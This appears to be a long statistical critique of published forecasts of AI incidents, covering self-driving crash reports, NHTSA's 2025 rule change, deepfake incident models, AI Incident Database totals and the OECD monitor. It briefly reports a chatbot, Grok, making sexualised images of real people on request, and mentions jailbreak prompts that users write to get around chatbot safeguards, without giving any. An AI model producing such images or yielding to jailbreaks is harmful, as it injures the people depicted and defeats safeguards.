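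Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents was roughly flat over these four years while the number per mile declined. They conclude that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate. The rate is also approximate because it divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

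The researchers say that the use of self-driving vehicles grew roughly a hundredfold over the full decade. Their estimated trend of 44% every 37 months implies that the number of incidents grew only about 3.5-fold, so recorded incidents per mile fell by around 96%. Safer cars may explain some of this fall, but journalists may also have stopped reporting every minor collision, and the database alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

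Mileage is a risky basis for forecasting the number of incidents in the database. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving vehicles in the United States drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. If incidents per mile had stayed constant, a rate of 0.8 incidents a month would have risen to 2.6. A forecast based on the long-run average assumes instead that incidents do not increase with mileage. The past decade suggests a number between these two forecasts, but closer to the average. The gap between the forecasts keeps growing as mileage increases, and Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

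### The 2025 change in federal crash reports

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has kept a separate nationwide count since 2021, which is much larger than California's. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA changed which crashes companies have to report.

According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the earlier rules covered every crash that involved an automated driving system. Under the new rules, companies no longer have to report a crash if all of the following are true:

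- they expect property damage of no more than $1,000
- another vehicle struck the self-driving one, not the other way round
- nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag opened, no vehicle needed a tow and no pedestrian or cyclist was hit

According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the aim was to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary self-driving car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies previously had to log minor incidents as crashes.

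The change therefore altered the federal count. It also largely ended duplicate reports, which several companies had often filed for the same crash. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of crash injuries, had to match reports by time, injury and vehicle movement to count crashes in the old data. A simple count of reports would drop in June 2025 even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

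NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the change in separate files (NHTSA, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*). Waymo (2025) had to combine the two when it updated its safety statistics for June 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for the change in reporting rules. They report 537 crashes in the federal data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and calculate that the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The new rules probably explain some of this fall. If 60% of the 2025 miles came after the rules changed in mid-June, the rules would have had to exclude about 70% of the crashes after that date to explain all of it. That is a large share, so the true rate probably fell too, but the published figures do not show by how much.

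A series that starts after the change avoids the problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance prices, counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. It estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that time, which gives 5.6 crashes per million miles. The mileage came from Waymo because NHTSA does not collect it.

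None of this affects the forecast by Abraham and colleagues, whose data end in February 2025 and do not include the federal reports. But anyone who used those reports to extend or check the forecast, by fitting a model to data from before and after June 2025, could mistake the effect of the new rules for an improvement in safety.

### Can experts read the counts?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no model fitted to the database alone can identify the phase of a risk, and that experts have to interpret the counts. To show how experts can do this, they read the incident reports. They excluded Teslas, because a human driver was supposed to supervise them, and focused on California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that risk therefore depends mainly on miles driven.

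From their reading, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the Cruise crash of October 2023 that led to its withdrawal. They report that this sequence matches two of the most important changes in the state's collision record.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. A statistical method found five changes in the state's record, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The first turning point is too early to compare with any of them. The second is six months from the nearest change, but about three-quarters of all months between January 2019 and February 2025 are within six months of one, so this match could easily happen by chance. The third, in October 2023, is a closer match at two months, although about a third of all months are within two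 months of a change. The reading also missed the changes of April 2020, February 2021 and November 2024.

The people who read the incident reports already knew the history. They say they deliberately used only the database, but anyone who studies self-driving cars would know that Cruise took its cars off the road in 2023. Their paper also presents the state's collision record before it describes the expert reading, and it reports no test with outside experts. The exercise shows that informed people can use the incident reports to explain past changes, but not that they could have recognised those changes at the time.

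Assuming that cars do not become more dangerous also limits the method, because experts then cannot tell from the counts whether one company's cars have. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation of the counts can detect changes in how widely companies use the cars, but not in the underlying risk.

In a fairer test, experts would make their forecasts before the outcomes are known, as the volunteers in Germany and Poland did for COVID-19. Researchers could give experts the database as it stood on a given date, ask them for probabilities for the number of incidents, or of California collisions, over the next 12 months, and compare their scores with those of a Poisson forecast based on the recent average. That baseline may be hard to beat for the database, but expert knowledge could help more with California's collisions, because a company's decision to expand or withdraw can change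 the count within months.

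## Deepfake incidents

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording, made or altered with AI, that imitates a real person. Abraham and colleagues chose deepfakes for their second case study because, unlike California's self-driving cars, deepfakes have no independent record to check against. Anonymous users often make them, and no regulator counts them. However, the AI Incident Database has far more deepfake incidents than self-driving ones, with 296 incidents and 1,114 reports between March 2017 and September 2025.

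The database averaged less than one deepfake incident a month until the end of 2022, then 6.7 a month from January 2023 to January 2025, and 13.2 a month in the last eight months of the series. Counts of this size provide more information for fitting a model than a series of zeros and ones. The researchers used an ARIMA model, Prophet and a Gaussian process, all closely related to the statistical models in the six-state COVID-19 comparison. Theirs is the closest published forecast of AI incidents to that comparison, although they tried no mechanistic model and forecast twelve months ahead instead of two weeks.

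### Three forecasts for the same year

The forecasts cover October 2025 to September 2026:

| Model | Incidents a month | 95% interval | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | 106 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | 197 |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | 31 |
| Average of the three | 9.3 | none given | 111 |

Abraham and colleagues report a disagreement of 46.7%, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts divided by the highest. The correct figure is 84%, from (16.4 − 2.6) / 16.4. Theirs matches the gap between Prophet and ARIMA, allowing for rounding, so the calculation probably left out the Gaussian process forecast.

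The average of 9.3 is close to the ARIMA forecast only because the other two forecasts lie about equally far above and below it. This isn't evidence that the three forecasts agree, and the researchers recommend planning for several scenarios.

The intervals also look too narrow. ARIMA's published fit implies a typical error of about 2.7 incidents one month ahead. A 95% interval for the first month should therefore run from about 3 to 14, and the intervals for later months should be wider. The published range of 5 to 12 is closer to an 80% interval.

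### Why the models disagree

In this version of ARIMA, each monthly change in the forecast after the first is a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.5 and the model first forecasts a fall of 2 incidents, it then forecasts falls of 1, 0.5 and so on, and the count levels off about 4 below where it started. This kind of model has no fixed mean, although the researchers describe the forecast as a return to a new, higher mean. The level where the forecast settles depends mostly on the latest counts, so a forecast of 8.8 suggests that those counts were already well below 13.2.

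The count of deepfake incidents rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, so Prophet's straight-line trend keeps rising. If the forecast used Prophet's default limit on where the trend can change slope, the last possible change was in December 2023. A decline in the summer of 2025 could then make the final segment slightly less steep but could not make it slope downwards.

In the COVID-19 study, the Gaussian process pulled forecasts back towards earlier levels, which helped it predict the end of a wave. For deepfakes, it pulls them towards the average of the whole series, 2.9 incidents a month, which includes almost six years with hardly any incidents. The forecast of 2.6 is close to that average. The horizon is also longer relative to the model's memory. Twelve months is half of the 24-month scale that the researchers estimated here, while two weeks was a quarter of the 56-day scale of the slow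 component in the COVID-19 model.

But the pull towards the mean can't explain the whole drop. With a 24-month scale, two months a year apart still have a correlation of 0.88. If only the latest level mattered, a count of 13.2 would fall to 2.9 + 0.88 × 10.3, or about 12, after a year. To reach 2.6, the model must also have extended a decline at the end of the data, as smooth Gaussian processes do for a while before they return to the mean. The researchers' adjusted series falls steeply between February and September 2025, though some of that fall may only reflect incidents that editors had not yet entered.

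### Three incidents become fifteen

All three models used counts that the researchers had corrected for reporting delay. The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, but the mean was 17 days. News outlets reported 97.7% of incidents within four months. The researchers therefore scaled up the counts for the last four months of the series, with a factor of up to five for the latest month. They do not give the factor they used for September 2025.

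If the database has three incidents for the latest month, a factor of five raises the count to fifteen, because it assumes that three is only 20% of the true number. The median delay doesn't support such a large correction. If half of all incidents reach the press within a day, about half of a month's incidents are already public on its last day. The factor should then be no more than about two, which would raise the count to six.

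The choice greatly affects a forecast that starts from the latest month. The table shows two such forecasts for the following year. One repeats the latest count, and the other is a weighted average of the latest count (30%) and an earlier forecast of 9 a month (70%).

| Factor | Latest month | Year's total, latest count repeated | Year's total, 30% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 36 | 86 |
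| 2 | 6 | 72 | 97 |
| 5 | 15 | 180 | 130 |

A large factor also magnifies chance variation. With a factor of five, each additional fake reported in the news adds five incidents to the estimate.

The real figures for September 2025 were much like this example. The researchers copied the database on 13 October. Judging by the titles in Atherton's quarterly lists of new entries, it then had about three AI fakes of real people dated September. By the end of July 2026 it had seven, so the September count should have been multiplied by at least 2.3. The August count rose from four or five to twelve or thirteen, so it needed an even larger correction, although August was a month older.

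Abraham and colleagues measured the time from an incident to the news report about it, but editors may add the incident to the database many months after that. In early 2026, for example, Atherton searched Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed. A correction based on press delays will miss such late additions, so a forecaster needs the date each entry was created. Without it, a backlog can look like a decline, which the Gaussian process would then extend into the next year.

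### GitHub stars and Google searches

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so there is no measure of exposure like miles driven. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share software and can star a project to bookmark it. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, six for faces or video and two for voices. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months, so a star from four years ago counts for a quarter of a new one.

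They then fitted a negative binomial regression, which in outline is

$$\text{expected incidents} = \text{stars} \times e^{\,\text{trend} \,+\, 0.633\, s}$$

Here $s$ is the number of Google searches for "deepfake", measured in standard deviations from its average. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the expected count by $e^{0.633}$, or 1.88. This estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.121), with a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

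Comparing incidents with stars can show whether incidents grew faster than programmers' interest in these eight projects. From February to September 2025, the database recorded more deepfake incidents than ever, but the number was about average after the regression adjusted for stars, searches and the trend. The researchers leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents.

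Stars are a poor measure of how many fakes people make, though, because someone can star a project without ever using it, and a single user can make thousands of fakes. The index also leaves out commercial apps and chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *Synthetic media generation technology* page links one such app, ClothOff, to fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school in 2023. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, reportedly made sexualised images of real people on request in December 2025. If users move from downloadable software to these services, incidents per star will rise even if each use is no more harmful than before.

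Adjusting for search interest is meant to correct for journalists and contributors finding more incidents when the public is interested in deepfakes. But incidents also cause searches, as when fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, so the adjustment removes part of a real increase too. Because tools, attention and incidents all surged within a few years, the regression has little basis for dividing the growth in incidents between tools and attention.

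Neither adjustment affected the three forecasts, which used only the corrected counts. Including stars and searches would have required forecasting them as well.

### Imitation and shared tools

Unlike robotaxi collisions, deepfake incidents might cause further incidents. A scammer can copy an advert that worked, and a pupil can learn from a classmate or the news that an app makes nude images. Atherton describes investment scams as variations on the same "playbook", in which a video of a famous person appearing to endorse a platform spreads on social media and victims transfer money. The Quantum AI scam has reportedly used fake celebrity endorsements in many countries since about 2020. If new scammers copy old ones, a model of deepfake incidents should include self-excitation.

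Shared tools can produce the same clusters without imitation. A new face-swapping program gives thousands of people the same ability at once, much as a newly published software flaw does for hackers. A single group can also create a cluster by placing many adverts. Two Bulgarian entries, both dated 4 May 2024, describe fake Facebook adverts for joint-pain products that used two different actors. They could easily belong to one campaign.

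The monthly counts do not settle whether incidents prompt imitation. The published averages for each period imply a variance at least six times the mean, mostly because of growth. The formula used earlier for cyberattacks would turn that into a branching ratio of about 0.6. After the researchers adjusted for the trend, stars and searches, the variance was only 1.85 times what a Poisson model predicts, which corresponds to a branching ratio of about 0.26. Even this could come from campaigns with several entries each. But the adjustments may also have removed some real imitation, since a much-copied fake also attracts searches.

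The order in which incidents enter the database is especially misleading. Five cases of fake sexual images of school pupils happened between October 2024 and October 2025, but they entered the database in January 2026 within a run of seven entries, which makes them look like a wave of copying. Three of them did happen within four weeks, but in Iowa, Pennsylvania and Malaysia.

Better evidence would trace links between individual incidents. Police and court files may record where an offender got the idea or the app. Reused footage, scripts or payment accounts can show that two adverts have the same maker, so neither imitated the other. Researchers could also take a school case that received heavy local coverage and check whether similar cases then became more common in that area than in comparable areas where people had not heard of it. This comparison would help distinguish imitation from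 the effect of a new app, which would raise the numbers in both. It would require incident dates and an equally thorough search for missed cases in every area.

Abraham and colleagues leave testing Hawkes processes on real and simulated incidents to future work. If the tests succeed and the effect of each incident fades as fast as in the cyberattack example, Hawkes processes would mostly help with forecasts a few weeks ahead.

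### What the database has recorded since

The researchers did not score the three forecasts, and they published no backtest or comparison with a simple baseline. The forecast year has since ended, but no one appears to have published a monthly count using their method. The researchers selected incidents with a language model that sorts entries into an MIT risk taxonomy. MIT publishes the results by year and finds that systems for generating video, voices or images, a broader group than deepfakes, now account for around half of reported incidents. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews counted 179 deepfakes among the 346 incidents of 2025, or about 15 a month. That count uses a different classification and mostly covers months before the forecasts begin.

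The titles and incident dates in Atherton's lists allow a rougher check. For the first four months of the forecast year, the table counts entries with "deepfake" in the title and, separately, all entries whose titles describe an AI fake of a real person, such as a cloned voice or an altered photo.

| Month of incident | "Deepfake" in the title | All AI fakes of real people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14 | 17 |
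| November 2025 | 6 | 11 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 20 |
| January 2026 | 5 | 18 |
| Average | 9 | 16.5 |

The narrow count matches ARIMA's forecast of 8.8 almost exactly, and the broad count matches Prophet's 16.4, so which model was more accurate depends on what counts as a deepfake. The narrow count is less reliable because it depends on the wording of titles. In October, 14 of the 17 titles used the word "deepfake", but in January only 5 of 18 did, and many of the others used "AI-generated" instead.

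Editorial decisions affect both counts. The mass of images that Grok made in December is a single entry, while many scam adverts each have their own. Atherton describes having to choose between logging another fake advert and waiting until there are enough to name a cluster, and has begun using one entry as a central node for the Quantum AI scam. If editors merged more adverts into such entries, the count would fall even if scammers placed the same number of adverts.

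The counts for past months are also still growing. On the broad definition, the count for October 2025 rose from 9 incidents in Atherton's first list to 17 by the end of July 2026. Reporting delay alone could explain why February to July 2026 have only 4 to 11 incidents a month so far. Atherton's list for those last months ends at Incident 1618, and by mid-November the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1828.

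The Gaussian process forecast 31 incidents for the whole year, but even the narrow count reached 36 in the first four months, and late entries can only increase the error. It is not yet clear which of the other two models is more accurate. By the end of July, the broad count was about 108, already more than ARIMA's forecast for the full year, while the narrow count was 51, less than half that forecast.

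## Yearly totals in the AI Incident Database

The forecasts for self-driving vehicles and deepfakes each covered one kind of incident, month by month. In November 2025, the team that won the AI Forecasting Hackathon, a competition run by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact, forecast yearly totals for all kinds of AI incident up to 2030. The team expected a 6- to 11-fold rise, and kept that headline figure when it revised the work in January 2026. It also published a backtest, which the vehicle and deepfake forecasts lack.

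### A growth curve with a bend in 2021

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for fitting trends to counts. In outline, its model is

$$\log \mu_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - 2021)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected number of incidents in year $t$. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line that bends in 2021. Before the bend, the expected count is multiplied by $e^b$ each year, and after it by $e^{b+c}$. The team put the bend there because the counts had risen faster since about that year.

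The full model also lets the line curve a little, limits extreme slopes and gives recent years more weight. A final step removes dips, so the model cannot forecast a decline.

The team made its forecast before 2025 ended, so it scaled up the count so far to estimate the full year. Suppose the database has 180 incidents dated January to October, and those months usually account for 80% of a year's incidents. The estimate for the full year would be 180 / 0.8 = 225. This allows for the months still to come, but not for incidents from earlier months that editors have yet to enter. The team acknowledges that its 2025 figure is too low for this reason.

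To get intervals, the team simulated many possible futures, each with a slightly different trend and random variation in growth. The middle 90% of the results forms the interval. Intervals based on Poisson scatter alone would have been far too narrow. A count expected to be 120 has a Poisson standard deviation of 11, but the team's forecast of 120 for 2023 was 29 too low.

One setting controls how much growth can vary in the simulations. With the setting at about 0.60, the intervals contained the true count in two of three test years. The team chose 0.686, where the intervals contained the true count in all three.

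### How 44.5% a year becomes 1,902 incidents

The median forecast is 302 incidents for 2025, then 438, 628, 907, 1,318 and 1,902 for 2030. Each year's figure is about 1.445 times the one before. In the team's data, the count rose by a factor of 1.443, from 149 in 2023 to 215 in 2024. The forecast therefore amounts to repeating that growth rate every year through 2030.

The 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500. The table shows the constant growth rates that lead from 302 to each end of that range:

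| Growth a year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 302 | 402 | 534 | 711 | 945 | 1,257 |
| 44.5% | 302 | 436 | 631 | 911 | 1,317 | 1,903 |
| 53% | 302 | 462 | 707 | 1,082 | 1,655 | 2,532 |

In 2026 the highest and lowest paths differ by only 60 incidents, but by 2030 the highest is twice the lowest. The team notes that growth would probably level off once AI is in use everywhere, but the model does not allow for this.

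A renewal equation with all its weight on the previous year and a reproduction number of 1.445 would give the same curve. A good fit to these totals would therefore not be evidence that incidents cause one another.

The interval for 2030 looks too narrow. Its width is only 0.66 times the median forecast, although uncertainty about growth should add up over five years. In the backtest, the intervals for one year ahead had an average relative width of 1.68, which presumably means 1.68 times the count. The paper does not explain the difference.

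The headline 6- to 11-fold rise is also measured from the wrong year. The team divided the ends of the 2030 interval by 215, which it describes as the scaled-up figure for 2025, but its own table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the forecast for 2025. By October 2025, the database already had more incidents for that year than for all of 2024, so 215 makes little sense as an estimate for all of 2025. Measured from 302, the forecast is a 4- to 8-fold rise in five years.

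A second model splits each total among seven kinds of risk, and some of its results come more from the method than from the data. Socioeconomic and environmental harms jump from 4 incidents in 2024 to 20 in 2025, while malicious use falls from 83 to 76. This happens because the model mixes each category's past share with an equal split, which pulls both small and large categories toward 43 of the 302 incidents. In the paper's table, failures of AI systems grow about fivefold from 2024 to 2030, the smallest multiple of the seven, although the paper lists them among the three fastest-growing risks.

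### Three test years

For the backtest, the team forecast the total for each year from 2022 to 2024 with a model fitted only to earlier years. The baseline was the average total for the previous three years multiplied by the average recent growth rate.

| Year | Recorded | Team's model | Error | Baseline | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | −7 | not published | about 3 either way |
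| 2023 | 149 | 120 | −29 | 128 | −21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | −11 | 160 | −55 |
| Average size of error | | | 15.7 | | 26.4 |

(The baseline's error for 2022 follows from its published average.)

The baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model has the lower average error only because of 2024. Without that year, the average error would be 18 for the model and 12 for the baseline.

The baseline was also bound to forecast too low once growth became fast. The average of the past three years reflects the level two years before the forecast year, and the baseline adds only one year of growth to it. If counts grew by a steady 44.5% a year, its forecast would be 28% too low every year. In 2024 it was 26% too low.

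A fairer rule is to multiply the latest count by its ratio to the previous year's count. For 2024 this gives 149 × 149 / 98 = 227, an error of 12, against 11 for the team's model. The regression's success in 2024 therefore shows that extending recent growth helps, but this simple rule was about as accurate.

Hindsight probably helped the model too, because the team chose the bend in 2021 after seeing the counts that followed, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have done. The 2022 forecast hardly tests the bend, because a model fitted to data up to 2021 has no later years from which to estimate the new slope. The 2023 forecast had one such year and the 2024 forecast had two.

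Three years of data can't show that the intervals are calibrated. The team adjusted the intervals until they contained all three outcomes, so full coverage was guaranteed. Even without adjustment, intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes would contain all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%).

### 215, 302 and 362

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes yearly totals from the same database. Its *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Most of the 147-incident gap between the 2025 total and the team's figure of 215 is not forecast error.

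The mix-up of years accounts for 87 of the 147 incidents, since the actual forecast was 302. Differences in coverage probably account for about 25 more. The team counted 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI counted 233. The team combined the database with a separate file of risk labels, which may have excluded incidents without a label. If its data missed the same share of incidents in 2025, the forecast of 302 would correspond to about 327 in Stanford HAI's series.

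The two sets of totals probably don't differ because of how incidents were dated. The team sorted incidents by the date recorded for the event, and Stanford HAI appears to have done the same. Stanford HAI notes that its totals for past years keep changing, which could not happen if it counted incidents by the date editors added them.

That leaves a shortfall of about 35, or 10%, which late entries could easily explain. The team had only an incomplete count for 2025, and Atherton lists 108 incidents that editors added between November 2025 and January 2026. Earlier totals have grown by more than 10% after their first publication. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023. *The 2025 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, which implies 149 for 2023.

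| Year of incident | First total from Stanford HAI | Later total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 123 | 149 |
| 2024 | 233 | 233 |
| 2025 | 362 | at least 399 by July 2026 |

The last figure comes from Atherton's list for May to July 2026, where at least 37 of the 148 new entries are dated 2025. Editors added all of them after Stanford HAI published its total in April. Unless they also removed or redated other entries, the total for 2025 had reached at least 399. Late entries may explain why the team started from too low a count, but even after the adjustment for coverage, the forecast is now 18% below the recorded total.

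Stanford HAI's total for 2024 remained 233, which is odd because editors were still adding incidents from that year in mid-2026. Stanford HAI may have repeated its earlier figure.

These revisions also make the backtest look better than a real forecast would have been. In spring 2024, a forecaster would have seen 123 incidents for 2023 and about 93 for 2022. Extending that growth rate to 2024 gives 163 incidents, while the same calculation with the revised data gives 227. The database has published weekly snapshots since March 2021, so researchers could rerun the test with the data available at the time.

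Using the totals as evidence of danger raises the same problem. Williams and Scurrell (2026) write in *The Watchtower Imperative* that documented harms have more than doubled since 2023, which they take as a sign that safety checks are falling behind the use of AI. They compare a revised total, 149, with a first total, 362. The first totals, 123 and 362, are more comparable and show almost a threefold rise. Neither comparison separates growth in harm from growth in recording.

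### Who fills the database

Anyone can submit a report, but few people do so regularly. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues credited 96 named submitters for a collection of more than 3,300 reports. The hackathon team notes that one person compiled half of the reports. If that person took a year off, the yearly total could fall even if just as many incidents occurred.

Stanford HAI finds that human editing gives better records than automatic collection but slows additions and favours English-language media and prominent incidents. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that the totals are probably too low, especially for regions with less media coverage.

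The work also depends on money. In January 2026, *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) described a tight budget and a jump in hosting costs the month before, and asked for donations and corporate sponsors. Donations pay for adding incidents as well as for servers, so a good fundraising year could raise the count.

The yearly totals depend on editorial rules about what counts as an incident and which year it is assigned to. Under the October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They normally leave out chatbot outages, laboratory demonstrations and errors that nobody relied on. They may enter a disinformation campaign as one incident and a notable video from it as another, so one campaign can add two or more incidents to the total.

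Under the guide, editors use the date when harm first occurred if it continues over several years. A case about software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate prices entered the database in mid-2026 with a date in June 2022, so it counts only towards the 2022 total. If editors don't know when the harm happened, they can use the date of a lawsuit or news report, which moves the incident to a later year.

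According to the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page, the database's chart of reporting lag counts time only up to the first published report, so it leaves out the time editors take to add an incident.

No one seems to have published a total for incidents dated 2026 so far. The incident numbers do show how many entries editors have added, whatever the date of the event:

| Period | New entries | Average a month |
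|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | about 210 | 60 |

Additions were almost flat for nine months and then rose by two-thirds. The search for older cases in Kosovo explains part of the rise in early summer. Only 72 of the first 122 entries on Atherton's list for May to July are dated 2026. If that share held for everything added since February, the database would have about 275 incidents for 2026 by mid-November. That is well below the team's forecast of 438, but the year has six weeks left, and incidents from 2026 will still be added in 2027 and beyond.

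Editors would have to add almost 160 incidents a month for 2030 alone to record the 1,902 that the team expects for that year. That is more than two and a half times their pace in autumn 2026, the fastest in the table.

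## Monthly totals in the OECD's news-based monitor

The AI Incident Database gained about 60 entries a month in autumn 2026, and the OECD's monitor gained more than ten times as many. Random variation is small relative to counts this large, since a Poisson count with a mean of 640 has a standard deviation of about 25, or 4%. The counts are still hard to forecast, mainly because the OECD has changed how it produces them.

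*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) forecasts the monitor's monthly totals up to 2030. Its data ran from January 2018 to October 2024 and included hazards as well as incidents. The count averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. Most of the paper is about how regulators should choose among more reports than they can handle, and the forecast is used to show that their workload may grow. The paper's simulations of regulators start from fixed average rates that add up to 42 reports a month, not from the forecast.

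### Exponential smoothing

The forecasting method was exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the current level and adjusts it after each new count:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\, \ell_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the count in month $t$, $\ell_t$ is the estimated level, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the level was 300, the new count is 400 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the new level is 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 300 = 330. The ARIMA forecast for self-driving vehicles used the same rule with an $\alpha$ of 0.046, which gave the newest count much less weight.

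In this simple form, the forecast is the same for every future month. A common extension adds a trend $b_t$, the estimated change per month:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\, b_{t-1}$$

The forecast for $h$ months ahead is then $\ell_t + h\,b_t$.

Suppose the level is 300 and the trend is 10 a month, so the forecast for the next month is 310. The actual count is 400. With $\alpha$ = 0.3 and $\beta$ = 0.2, the new level is 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 310 = 337, and the new trend is 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 10 = 15.4. If this happens in October 2024, the forecast for November is about 352 and the forecast for December 2030, 74 months ahead, is about 1,477. If the count had been 310 as expected, the forecast for December 2030 would have been 1,050, so 90 extra entries in one month raise the forecast for that month by more than 400.

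### What the scenarios assume

Cebrian and colleagues present three scenarios. The growth rates below are the constant rates that would lead from 500 entries a month in October 2024 to each figure by January 2030:

| Scenario | Assumption | Entries a month by 2030 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Unchecked use of AI | Above 2,500 | 36% or more |
| Average | Regulation slows growth | About 1,000 | 14% |
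| Best | Strong oversight, decline after 2025 | Possibly below the 2024 level | Negative |

Smoothing one series with one set of weights gives only one forecast. The counts can provide a level and a slope for autumn 2024, but they contain no information about future regulation. The differences between the three scenarios must therefore come largely from the researchers' assumptions, and the researchers do not explain how they turned those assumptions into numbers. Even the worst scenario has much slower growth than the past, when the monthly total rose from 20 in 2018 to 500 in late 2023, or about 80% a year.

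The researchers also project that incidents involving robustness and digital security alone could exceed 1,000 a month by 2030. That is more than the total for all incidents in the average scenario, so this projection only fits something closer to the worst scenario.

Their evidence that intervention can lower such counts comes from jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The number of these prompts fell after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, and the researchers compare this fall with a projection of the earlier growth. But a company can fix its own product much faster than a regulator can act, and the researchers assume that growth would otherwise have continued.

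Cebrian and colleagues give no smoothing weights or prediction intervals for their forecast, and they do not report testing it on held-out months. Nobody else appears to have tested it either. The scenarios have no probabilities and together cover almost any outcome up to 2030, so a CRPS cannot be calculated for them.

### From news articles to a monthly count

The monitor takes its news articles from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. According to the OECD, about 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the majority classification. If two of three articles about an event describe only a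 possible harm, the event is classified as a hazard. Finally, another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge them.

Later coverage can still become a separate entry, because the software adds articles to an event for only four days. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in March, the victim's family sues in May and a court rules in November. The monitor could have three entries, one in each month, while the AI Incident Database would have one incident with several reports. If three in every ten events get one later entry, about 23% of entries are follow-ups (3 out of 13). These follow-ups could falsely appear as contagion in a Hawkes process, as could press reports on self-driving cars.

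Entries from September 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show problems with both dating and duplication. One incident, dated 14 September, is Iowa's plan to distribute money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers, so the date is when the news appeared, not when the harm occurred. Two hazards dated 12 September describe the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for slower AI development, which suggests that the software can miss duplicates even on the same day.

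The hazard class is very broad, and it made up 37% of entries in the totals that Mengesha and colleagues reported. In June 2026 the OECD listed as hazards a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot drowning swimmers, an app by Mexican students to predict forest fires, and a warning about an investment bubble. By mid-July, the explanations that the OECD publishes with each entry referred to a class called "Beneficial Use", which is not part of the published method. Such a class could keep some similar entries out in future and lower the count without any change in risk.

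### The change of method in November 2024

Until November 2024, the monitor used an older kind of classifier and wider definitions of "incident" and "AI system". According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, an incident could be an unexpected event that caused no harm, such as a system performing worse than expected in a way that might reduce trust in it. An AI system could be any system that took over part of a decision from people, even a simple statistical credit score.

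The classifier worked on single sentences and was trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar sentences that were not incidents. In a test on 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents, it identified 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the sentences it accepted were incidents, which implies it wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 non-incidents. The OECD had chosen difficult examples, so the error rate on ordinary news was probably lower. But non-incidents vastly outnumber incidents in the news, so false entries may still have made up far more than 11% of the old series.

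The data for the forecast end in October 2024, just before the OECD changed its method, so the forecast extends a series made with the old method. The OECD has counted every month since with the new one. It is also reclassifying older entries, which it said was already under way in September 2025, so the counts for 2018 to 2024 can change long after the events.

### The same months in different versions

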